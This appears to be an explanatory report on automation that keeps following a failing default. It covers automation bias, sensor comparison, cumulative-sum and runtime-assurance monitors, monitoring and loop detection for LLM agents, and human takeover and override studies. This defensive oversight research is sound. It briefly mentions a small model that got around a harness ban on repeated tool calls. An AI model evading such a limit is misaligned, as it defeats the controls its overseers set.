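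People can also miss a contrary detail in plain view. *Being Analog* asks readers how many animals of each type Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. They would not make the mistake if the question named Clinton instead. Norman sees this as a strength, because correcting small slips without thinking helps a listener follow ordinary speech. The same habit would make an operator likely to overlook a wrong reading that is close to the expected one, which can happen with an altimeter near the ground.

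The opposite fault exists in people too. Woods and Cook describe operators who jump from one problem to the next and never form a coherent picture of any of them. Control room operators have to ignore most changes, since most mean nothing, and deciding which to ignore is easier in hindsight. In a study Woods and Cook cite, anaesthetists read accounts of a patient's care that were identical except for the outcome, and they judged the care more harshly when the outcome was bad. Readers of accident reports are likely to make the same mistake about a crew, and probably about a machine.

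### Following a machine against the instruments

People who supervise automation face a contrary signal when their own instruments disagree with the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students performed a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that reported problems and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but less reliable than the gauges, which were never wrong.

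On six occasions the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed. Students without an aid responded to 97 percent of these problems, while those with one responded to 59 percent. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

The two groups can be compared fairly because both had the same gauges and the same problems. Students with an aid probably looked at the gauges less, which would explain the first result. Not looking may also explain some of the second, but students who did see that the aid and the gauges disagreed gave the aid too much weight. The gauges were never wrong, so the aid's good record did not justify following it over them.

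Professional pilots made similar errors. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulator study in which a false message reported an engine fire while the other engine indications remained normal. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there, so pilots' own accounts are a poor guide to what they noticed at the time.

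The pilots who shut down a healthy engine abandoned a sound default on a false alarm, which is a different error from continuing with a failed plan. A fire is dangerous enough that a pilot might reasonably act on a single warning, but the false memories suggest that many of the pilots did not weigh the warning against the normal readings at all.

None of these experiments put an artificial agent in the human role. One could give a language model the same gauges and the same unreliable aid, and compare how often it follows the aid with how often people do. In the closest existing tests, models changed a correct answer after reading a false sentence, but they had no instruments to check.

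Woods and Cook report that ending a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh view of the situation. A supervisor who has been reading the machine's output for hours does not have a fresh view. If the supervisor tends to follow the machine, the two will often be wrong at the same time, and the supervisor will provide less protection than their skill would suggest.

### Acting outside the rules

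When people do notice a problem and judge it correctly, they can sometimes respond in ways nobody planned. *Being Analog* describes human decisions as flexible because people can modify them in special circumstances, and suggests that a navy that strictly followed its formal procedures and ranks would probably have more accidents. Woods and Cook likewise say that skilled staff routinely work around obstacles and close gaps between plans and real situations. A conventional controller cannot improvise in this way. MCAS, for example, could only trim the nose down or not, whatever the sensor readings were.

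Human operators often have less freedom than they appear to. Woods and Cook recount the crash of an airliner at Dryden, Ontario, in 1989, which killed 24 people. The aircraft could not carry both all the waiting passengers and enough fuel to reach its destination. The captain chose to leave passengers behind, but the airline overruled him, so the aircraft had to make an extra stop at Dryden for fuel. Freezing rain began there. The crew had to keep an engine running, because the aircraft's auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment for restarting the engines. But the rules prohibited de-icing with an engine running. The captain tried to take off, and the aircraft crashed with ice on its wings.

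Cancelling the flight would have stranded a full aircraft at a small airport, cost the airline money and perhaps brought the pilot a penalty, though in hindsight he looks as if he ignored an obvious danger. Ground equipment, or an airline that accepted cancellations, might have removed this conflict, but a better ability to notice ice would not have.

People's freedom to depart from a rule can also make things worse. In Austin, several human drivers passed a stopped school bus with its lights flashing, while a Waymo correctly waited behind it.

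Language-model agents do not fit well into the old contrast between human operators and machines, because they can choose actions that no programmer listed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so when it took a meeting time from a time-zone tool, and so did the small model that got around Gumaan's ban on repeated calls. Neither solved the problem, because they lacked an accurate view of what had gone wrong, which a person improvising in a cockpit also needs.

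The *Baba Is You* experiment comes closest to a matched test of this ability, because players can rewrite the rules. People and models played the same levels, but the people watched a tutorial video first. Contrary rules reduced people's success far less than Gemini 3 Pro's. But the game permits players to rewrite rules. A stricter test would give people and agents the same tools, time and records, and a task that no approved procedure can complete. It would also have to include cases in which the right decision is to stop and ask, since otherwise an agent that always improvises would get the best score.

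## Tests of monitors that detect a failing default

Human supervisors often don't notice when a machine's default stops working, so engineers also build automatic monitors. A monitor can compare sensors, count failures, calculate where the machine is heading, or look for abnormal inputs and behaviour. All these designs miss some faults and raise some false alarms.

### Comparing sensors

Suppose the overheated house has two hall thermometers, one reading 17 °C and the other 26 °C. The difference shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The controller can only switch to a fallback that needs neither reading, much as the redesigned 737 MAX software turns MCAS off when its two sensors disagree. If a third thermometer reads 27 °C, the controller can use the middle value, 26 °C, and keep operating. However wrong one sensor is, it can't push the middle value outside the range of the two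 good ones.

If each of the three thermometers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together in about three months out of a million. But suppose one failure in twenty has a cause that affects all three, such as a manufacturing fault. All three will then fail together in about 50 months out of a million, far more often than if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth identical thermometer would not help, because it would share the fault, and if all of them read 17, comparing the readings would not reveal it.

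A shared cause can also disable enough sensors to defeat a majority vote. In 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same angle. The crew slowed the aircraft to test its automatic stall protection, which did not activate, and all seven people aboard died.

Identical copies of a program are especially prone to shared faults, because they make the same mistake when given the same input. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that these software faults are the main concern among failures with a shared cause, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components, and recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor. In the house, a gas meter that shows five hours of continuous burning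 would be a better check on the hall thermometer than a second thermometer of the same make.

### Counting failures with a cumulative sum

A monitor can also check whether the default still works as often as it should. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. After each result, it updates the score S:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ln(probability of the result after a change / probability of the result before a change))

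The monitor raises an alarm when its score, S, reaches a chosen threshold. Because S can't fall below zero, a long record of success doesn't offset later evidence of a change.

In the chest puzzle, the key fails 20 percent of the time with a normal lock and always fails with a changed one. Each failure therefore adds ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61, to the score. A success resets the score to zero because it is impossible after a change. The alarm comes after two failures in a row with a threshold of 3.2, and after three with a threshold of 4.8. The table assumes that failures are independent.

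| Failures in a row needed for an alarm | Chance that this many attempts all fail with a normal lock | Average number of attempts before a false alarm | Longest delay after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 30 | 2 attempts |
| 3 | 0.8% | 155 | 3 attempts |
| 4 | 0.16% | 780 | 4 attempts |

If a monitor waits for one more failure before raising an alarm, false alarms become about five times rarer. The wait is worthwhile if an extra failed attempt is nearly harmless, as with a calendar lookup, but not if each attempt pushes an aircraft's nose down.

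*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) says that such tests aim to detect a change as quickly as possible while controlling false alarms, and traces the approach to a 1954 paper by Page. The test needs no prior, unlike the calculation of belief in the chest puzzle. A designer who doesn't know how often locks change can still choose a threshold based on how many false alarms users will tolerate.

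The test is more useful when a change makes the default worse without breaking it. Suppose the key works 40 percent of the time after a change. A failure then adds ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, to the score, and a success subtracts 0.69. Two failures, a success and two more failures give scores of 1.10, 2.20, 1.50, 2.60 and 3.70, the last of which passes a threshold of 3.2. A monitor that required three failures in a row would not have detected the change in these five attempts.

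Failures that cluster cause extra false alarms. The bent key, for example, tends to stay jammed, so the chance of two failures in a row with a normal lock is 12 percent instead of 4.

### A simple controller in reserve

Sensor comparisons and failure counts can show that something is wrong, but they don't provide a safe response. *Runtime assurance* combines the monitor with a fallback. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a much simpler one stands by. Engineers have rigorously checked that the simple controller keeps the machine safe under stated conditions. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe.

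Suppose a car has a simple controller that only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the module must switch to the simple controller when an obstacle is about 42 metres away. If a wet road halves the braking, that distance rises to about 82 metres. A module that always assumes a wet road will often brake needlessly on a dry one.

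*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to maintain or recover safety, so a learned controller can be highly capable while its authority remains conditional. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes some designs that avoid a sudden switch by gradually changing the complex controller's command to keep it within safety limits.

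The US Air Force uses a closely related design, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system pulls the aircraft up, because the pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, possibly a later count. The laboratory also states that 75 percent of deaths in F-16 fighters come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Unlike the saves, which happened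 in service, the 98 percent figure describes what the system should be able to do.

Fighters often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up early would interfere with normal flying. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, and AFRL describes the recovery as starting "at the last instant". Waiting this long is safe only because the pull-up is quick and dependable. The monitor also has its own defaults, because it relies on satellite positioning and the terrain map, and it would not detect a mast missing from the map.

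This success is harder to repeat in machines without a good fallback. An aircraft close to the ground can nearly always climb, but a car that stops on a freeway may be hit from behind. No simple verified program can finish a data analysis for a language-model agent, so the agent's fallback is usually to stop or ask a person.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car's decision module can use a formula for stopping distance, but nobody can write a similar formula for every input that a neural network handles correctly. A common alternative is to record normal examples and raise an alarm when a new input differs too much from them. Many detectors use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an input is from the average, adjusted for how much the measurements usually vary and how they move together. In the heated house, 17 °C is normal in the hall and 26 °C is normal in the bedroom,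 but the two together are unusual, which a detector that examined each reading separately would miss.

Such detectors can miss a failing default when the inputs look normal. A chest with a changed lock looks like any other, so a detector that examines only the chest will never flag the change. It also needs to check what happens when the player uses the key.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied both ideas to language-model agents. The monitor learned only from successful runs. At each step, a small network predicted measurements of the agent's next step, such as its wording, its choice of tool and how long it took. The monitor kept a cumulative sum of the prediction errors, so several slightly odd steps could together trigger an alarm. Dubey set the threshold so that about 5 percent of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. Most of the failures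 were planted so that Dubey would know when each began. The table gives the range of results across several sets of runs with real tools.

| Type of failure | Share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48 to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17 to 100% |
| Drifting away from the goal | 66 to 86% on four of five sets |
| Receiving damaged data | 5 to 50% |
| Receiving the wrong document | 0 to 20% |

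The monitor detected changes in the agent's actions well but false content poorly, because an agent that uses the wrong document behaves much as usual. Adding measurements of the content raised detection of content failures from 28 to 59 percent overall.

What counts as normal also depends on the model. A monitor trained on one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, raised alarms on 75 percent of successful runs by another, Llama 3.1 8B, and could not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. After retraining on Llama's successful runs, it ranked a failed run as more abnormal than a successful one about 88 percent of the time. A company that replaces the model in its agent therefore has to retrain the monitor too. Otherwise the monitor will keep using the old model's behavior as its default.

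The monitor also needed time to accumulate evidence. In runs collected by other researchers, 61 percent of failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, and the monitor detected only 4.8 percent of failures overall. It detected 51 percent when at least nine steps remained after the first error. On a small set of failures that had not been planted, it ranked runs no better than chance until Dubey retrained it.

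A simpler check recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results the agent had received. It caught 60 percent of failures with no false alarms in 63 successful runs. On the same runs, the learned monitor caught 54 percent of failures, with a 17 percent false-alarm rate. Also checking that the agent had made every required call raised detection to 96 percent. This kind of check works only on tasks whose answers a program can recalculate, which excludes much of what people ask agents to do.

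Dubey then used the alarms to repair runs. The harness returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and restarted it from there. This recovered 45 percent of the failures, compared with 16 percent for simply trying again, and overall success rose from 52 to 73 percent.

### Detecting loops in agents

Even the newest models sometimes repeat an action that has no effect. In *RoboQuest* (2026), models had to open a box held shut by a chain of sliding bolts. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 94.4 percent of attempts when it could see how the bolts blocked each other, but in 36.8 percent when a cover hid this and it had to learn by trying. In 12 of 26 failed attempts, it pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. GPT-6 Astra did about equally well with and without the cover.

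The simplest loop detector looks for exact repeats. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns the tool name and arguments of each call into a short code and compares it with the codes of the last 20 calls. It catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added it because limits on the total number of steps reacted too slowly.

Exact matching misses repeated actions that vary slightly. It would have missed the model in Gumaan's experiment that added part of an error message to its failed call. It can also raise a false alarm when repetition makes sense, as when an agent checks every minute whether a long job has finished. In the box puzzle, pulling the same bolt again is reasonable once another bolt has moved.

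After detecting a loop, the harness has to interrupt it. In *RADAgent* (2026), an agent that analyses genetic data receives a message telling it to stop and summarise its work. The message stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and a limit on calls ended the other two. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 57 to 98 percent. A summary ends the loop even if the agent has not finished the job.

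*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get stuck agents working again. The monitor uses fixed rules to detect repeated actions, too many steps in one phase of the work, or a skipped phase such as testing. It blocks the more serious mistakes and lets the agent continue after the others. In both cases the agent receives advice, often from a stronger language model. The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs.

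| Agent's model | No monitor | Standard advice when a rule is broken | Stronger model advises every five steps | Stronger model advises when a rule is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from the stronger model's help. But the last two columns use the same adviser, and all three agents did better when it gave advice only after the monitor had found a problem. Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked for corrections tends to find something to correct. In one run with regular advice, the agent had just opened the code containing the bug when it received mistaken advice to keep searching. It spent the next five steps searching and never fixed the bug.

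### Limits on steps and spending

A step limit stops a loop even when the detector misses it, provided the limit covers that loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to search the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run indefinitely. The program flagged 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code. In one project, a planner kept calling a language model until it returned a plan in the right format, with no limit on attempts.

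Popular agent frameworks provide limits, but developers sometimes leave them out, disable them or put them in the wrong place. For example, a ten-turn limit doesn't end the run if an outer loop keeps restarting the agent. The 47 projects are less than 1 percent of those searched. The search also covers only loops visible in the code, so it can't find an agent that has a proper limit but wastes every step up to it.

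A tighter limit saves money but may stop an agent that would have succeeded. In *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026), an agent answering 217 difficult questions about videos had to give an answer when it reached its limit. It was right 43.8 percent of the time with a limit of 125 steps and 42.9 percent with 150, so the extra steps did not measurably improve accuracy. Warning the agent once it had used 65 percent of its steps reduced the text it processed by about 12 percent. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), however, agents in some cases did much better after the researchers removed a spending limit. One agent in that study stopped after 49 answers with almost its whole budget left, which an upper limit cannot prevent.

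A harness can stop a run that looks unlikely to succeed before it reaches its limit. *BAGEN* (2026) asked the model at each turn whether it could still finish within its budget, and stopped the run if it answered no. This saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used on failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. With GPT-5.2, the method saved the most tokens but also stopped the most runs that would have succeeded.

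*Doomed from the Start* (2026) presents a method that predicts failure from a model's internal activity and lets the user choose what share of successful runs to protect. On a crafting game, the method cut the generated text by 60.2 percent when protecting 90 percent of successful runs and by 45.0 percent when protecting 95 percent. The method needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

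### Retries and false readings

Once a monitor has stopped a failing attempt, the harness has to decide what the agent should see when it tries again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that the record of a failed attempt contaminates later ones. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later attempt with a lower probability p₁, so the chance of success within K attempts is

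p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

A coding agent solved 76.1 percent of problems on its first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If the attempts had been independent, each with the same chance of success, it would have solved 98.6 percent within three. The actual figure fits a model in which each retry after a failure has an 11.3 percent chance of success.

That match doesn't test the model, because Yang calculated p₁ from the same figure. The problems left after a first failure are also harder than average, and that alone could explain the 11.3 percent chance of solving them. Yang's comparison with another agent supports this explanation. That agent started afresh each time, so earlier failures couldn't contaminate its retries. It solved 33.2 percent of problems on its first attempt and 49.5 percent within five, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7 percent. Yang nevertheless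 recommends clearing the context before every retry, the remedy that made repeated calls more common in Gumaan's experiment.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found that false feedback can reduce repetition. In a simulation, GPT-4o had to open a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which blocked others. The researchers sometimes reported that a part had moved when it had not, or the reverse. With accurate reports, the model solved the puzzle in 23.3 percent of trials. When 40 percent of the reports were false, it solved the puzzle in about two-thirds of trials, 2.85 times the rate with accurate reports.

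With the false reports, the model was also about 26 percent less likely to repeat a sequence of three or more moves. The reports probably helped by changing the context, which made the model less likely to write the same moves again. This is only a correlation, from 30 trials at each level of error, and GPT-4o is an old model. A simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded every time with accurate readings, so those readings were not harmful in themselves. A loop detector can interrupt repetition without giving the agent false information.

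### Checking whether stored beliefs still hold

Loop detectors react to repeated actions, but an agent can rely on an outdated belief without repeating itself. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five models in a grid game where conditions changed every 25 steps. The stronger models scanned and measured their surroundings early on and then almost stopped, although the game kept changing. Some failed to adjust after a change.

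*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds checks into the agent's memory. The agent stores each belief as a testable claim, such as "using the blue key on this door unlocks it", together with the evidence for it. A new claim can't guide the agent's plans until separate tests support it. When a prediction fails, the system narrows the claim to cases where it still holds. If too little evidence remains, the agent stops using the claim, and repeated failures can permanently retire it.

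In one test, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 played 40 rounds of a game in which it had to find a key, open a door and pick up a box. After round 20, the door required a different key, and the agent was not told. Its success rate then rose from 62 to 95 percent in one version of the game, rose from 78 to 82 percent in a second, and fell from 83 to 78 percent in a third. The 62 percent is low partly because the agent spent early rounds experimenting.

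The same agent without learned rules almost never succeeded in the two harder versions. That comparison shows the value of the whole system, but not of dropping outdated rules, since an agent without learned rules has none to drop. When the researchers removed deliberate experiments from the system, success fell to the level of the agent without rules.

The game suits this method because its rules work every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that settings with random failures need statistical tests instead of simple counts. A cumulative sum could be one such test.

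### When most alarms are false

Suppose a machine develops one real fault in 10,000 hours, and its monitor catches every fault but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the monitor will raise one real alarm and ten false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. Making the monitor more sensitive can't improve this, because it already catches every fault. False alarms would have to become ten times rarer for half the alarms to be real.

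When failures are rarer, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. Dubey's learned monitor caught 54 percent of failures and raised alarms on 17 percent of successful runs. At those rates, about three-quarters of its alarms are real if half of an agent's runs fail, but only about 3 percent are real if one run in 100 fails. A monitor that works well on an agent that fails often can therefore become a nuisance once developers improve the agent.

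A second check can remove many false alarms. The first stage of Hou and colleagues' search flagged 340 possible endless loops, of which 272 were false. A language model then reviewed them and removed all but six of the false ones, while keeping all 68 real ones. The second check has to use different evidence or reasoning, because a copy of the first would repeat its mistakes.

Even if only one alarm in eleven is real, an automatic fallback is worthwhile when missing a fault is more than ten times as bad as falling back needlessly. A crash is far worse than an unnecessary climb, so an aircraft should pull up even if far fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. For an agent halfway through a long and expensive job, stopping may be nearly as bad as the fault, and it is better to respond to a doubtful alarm with a milder step, such as saving the work and running another test.

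Fallbacks can cause accidents, so a needless one can be worse than the nuisance assumed in this calculation. Suppose an undetected fault leads to an accident half the time, and the fallback prevents this but causes an accident of its own in one activation out of 100. Over 10,000 hours, the machine averages 0.5 accidents without a monitor. With the monitor, it enters the fallback eleven times and averages 0.11 accidents. If the fallback instead causes an accident in one activation out of 20, the average with the monitor rises to 0.55, and the machine is safer without it, even though the monitor catches every fault.

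In this example, ten of the eleven activations happen when nothing is wrong. Engineers naturally test a fallback by creating the fault it is meant to handle, such as a failed sensor or an obstacle in the road. They also need to test it in ordinary conditions, for example by triggering a sudden stop in normal traffic, because that is when the machine will use it most.

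## Tests of overrides that let people stop or correct a machine

Unlike an automatic fallback, an override works only if a person knows that the default is failing, has time to act, has a control that can overrule the automation, and makes a correction that lasts. If each of these four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the override would work only about two-thirds of the time.

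The crew approaching Amsterdam in 2009 did not notice the loss of thrust in time because the autopilot masked it. Automation that fails without an alert is a recognised problem in cars too. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of experiments with drivers, lists such failures among the factors that significantly influence how long a driver takes to respond. People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, even when their own instruments contradict it.

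Knight Capital's router built up unintended positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so even a supervisor who understood the fault at once would not have had time to enforce the $2 million limit by hand.

Near Nagoya, the autopilot cancelled the first officer's push on the control column. On Lion Air 610, the captain's trim switches worked, but MCAS soon pushed the nose down again. A language-model agent can similarly lose a user's correction if its harness shortens a long context and removes the message containing it.

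### How long drivers need

Researchers have measured how long people need to intervene most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves within certain limits and otherwise ask the driver to take over. *Takeover time* is usually the time from that request, or from the event that calls for action, to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. The *time budget* is how long the driver has before the car reaches a limit or hits something.

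*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how much the average changed when experimenters varied one condition.

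| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Request to take over, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

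Each comparison in the last row is based on five or fewer studies. In the first row, drivers with a longer time budget take over more slowly because they use the extra time to check their mirrors and move into a better position, not because they are less able to brake. Takeover time therefore measures both how hurried drivers are and how fast they can react.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to make non-urgent takeovers during normal motorway driving, sometimes while reading a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Reading made the responses slower and more variable. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports Eriksson's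 warning that giving drivers, say, seven seconds, based on studies of emergencies, could make them swerve or brake harshly when there was no emergency.

Experiments may also underestimate how long drivers take to respond to a request to take over. Most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected tested the same people under several conditions, and drivers who have already had one request respond about a second faster to the next. An owner whose car has driven correctly for months has not had that practice.

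### Why a short average does not make a handover safe

Collisions depend on the slowest drivers, and an average takeover time doesn't show how slow they are. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that a few drivers take far longer than the rest. In one experiment they list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.8 seconds.

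If takeover times with that mean and spread follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape, about 5 percent of drivers would need more than seven seconds, the time experimenters often allow, and about 0.8 percent would need more than ten. A designer who assumed a symmetrical bell curve would expect only 0.02 percent to need more than ten seconds, an underestimate by a factor of about 40.

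Some drivers never take over. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies left these drivers out of their averages because they had no takeover time to record. If 19 drivers take over in two seconds and the twentieth never does, the reported average is two seconds.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Drivers react fastest when a crash is already close, so this doesn't mean that reacting quickly causes crashes. But a manufacturer can't present a low average takeover time as evidence of safety.

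Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied the period after a driver first touches the brake, while the car is still slowing down. They used recordings made on real roads from 364 drivers of cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. They analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or continued to follow another car. Their main measure was time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

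In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

Time to collision can keep falling after a driver starts to brake. If s is the gap and c the closing speed, it rises only when the car slows, relative to the one ahead, by more than c²/s. With a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds, and the car must slow by more than 3.3 metres per second squared for it to rise at once. A driver who brakes at 2 metres per second squared will still avoid the car ahead, with 5 metres to spare, but the time to collision will fall to about 2.2 seconds before it recovers. If the car ahead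 then brakes too, those 5 metres may not be enough.

These recordings show that a time budget has to cover more than the driver's reaction. They don't show that taking over made matters worse, because drivers intervene when a situation is already deteriorating, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done if they had left it on. The drivers also used or contributed to an open-source driving system, and they may be more attentive than most.

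Liang and colleagues therefore define the time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. From ten experiments they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. Even this may be too short, because in eight of the eleven experiments they list with a recommended budget, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested, so those experiments could not show whether more time would have been better. However, if the budget is very long, a driver may see no reason for the request and treat it as a false alarm.

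### Disconnecting, overpowering and limiting the automation

A control can disconnect the automation, overpower it while a person keeps acting, or limit in advance how much it can do.

Disconnecting the automation makes a correction last, because the automation can't act again until somebody switches it back on. But it also stops whatever the automation was doing well, and it leaves the machine in the state the automation had put it in, as the crew of Ethiopian 302 found after they cut off MCAS. A disconnect switch is therefore most useful early, before the automation has done much that needs to be undone.

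Overpowering the automation is quicker and more natural than switching it off. A driver who turns the wheel against a lane-keeping system does not have to find a switch or know which mode the car is in. But the automation may resume when the driver lets go. On the Turkish flight, the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle after the first officer had begun to push them forward.

Wang and Zhou note that braking commonly switches off speed assistance, while pressing the accelerator may switch it off or only suspend it, depending on the car. A driver who changes cars could believe the assistance is off when it is about to resume.

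A limit on a system's authority needs no human action when a fault occurs, so it protects people who have not noticed the fault and can give them more time to notice it. Suppose a faulty steering system makes a car drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, with one metre to spare. The driver has two seconds to respond, which is less than the average takeover time. If the system can move the car sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the driver has five seconds.

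The limit also restrains the automation when it is right. A steering system that weak could not swerve around an obstacle, and the braking limits in Uber's test car kept it from slowing as hard as it might have in Tempe. Designers can combine the methods so that a limit gives the person time, the person's control overrides the automation immediately, and the automation disconnects if the person keeps resisting it. Such a disconnection would have helped on Lion Air 610.

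### When staff overrule an algorithm

People may use a working override badly. Companies keep overrides partly because algorithms can make absurd mistakes. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an automated system that priced a textbook at $23 million and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01. Those errors were obvious, but most overrides concern smaller differences, and the evidence on them is less favourable to people.

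*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets most of Zalando's prices, and managers who specialise in a type of clothing can override it with a bigger discount. The researchers let managers propose changes as usual, then secretly blocked those changes for a randomly chosen group of products.

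The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products. It included only the half of the managers' changes that a forecast had ranked as worst for the profit margin. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products and blocked changes of every quality. The table compares products whose proposed changes the researchers blocked with similar products whose changes went through.

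| Result of blocking the managers' changes | Changes predicted to be poor | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About 30% higher | About 14% higher |
| Units sold | 65% lower | 39% lower |
| Revenue | 60% lower | 38% lower |
| Profit | 237% higher | No clear difference |

The profit figure in the first column looks large partly because it is a percentage of a small base. The second experiment is more informative about overrides in general. Blocking the half of the changes that the forecast ranked better reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it, although the latter result could be chance. Good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out, and the company could tell many of them apart before they took effect.

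The managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm had no data on, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could adjust to each market. They could also exceed the limits that Zalando places on its algorithm, such as a maximum weekly price change. Huelden and colleagues believe that this freedom explains some of the successful overrides, because a large change is safer when an expert's judgment matches the forecast. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. Two weeks may also be too short to show the full benefit of clearing stock before a season ends.

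Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer significantly reduced profitability overall. However, the merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at another large retailer improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when they gave in to pressure from people with a stake in the forecast. A merchant's knowledge can improve on the software's default for a new product because there is little sales history behind it. For an old product, the software's default already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

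Removing people's discretion can also do harm. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) compared case lists drawn up by managers with lists drawn up by an algorithm at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The algorithm replaced the managers' judgment, so the study did not test overrides directly, but the result suggests that managers were using knowledge the algorithm lacked.

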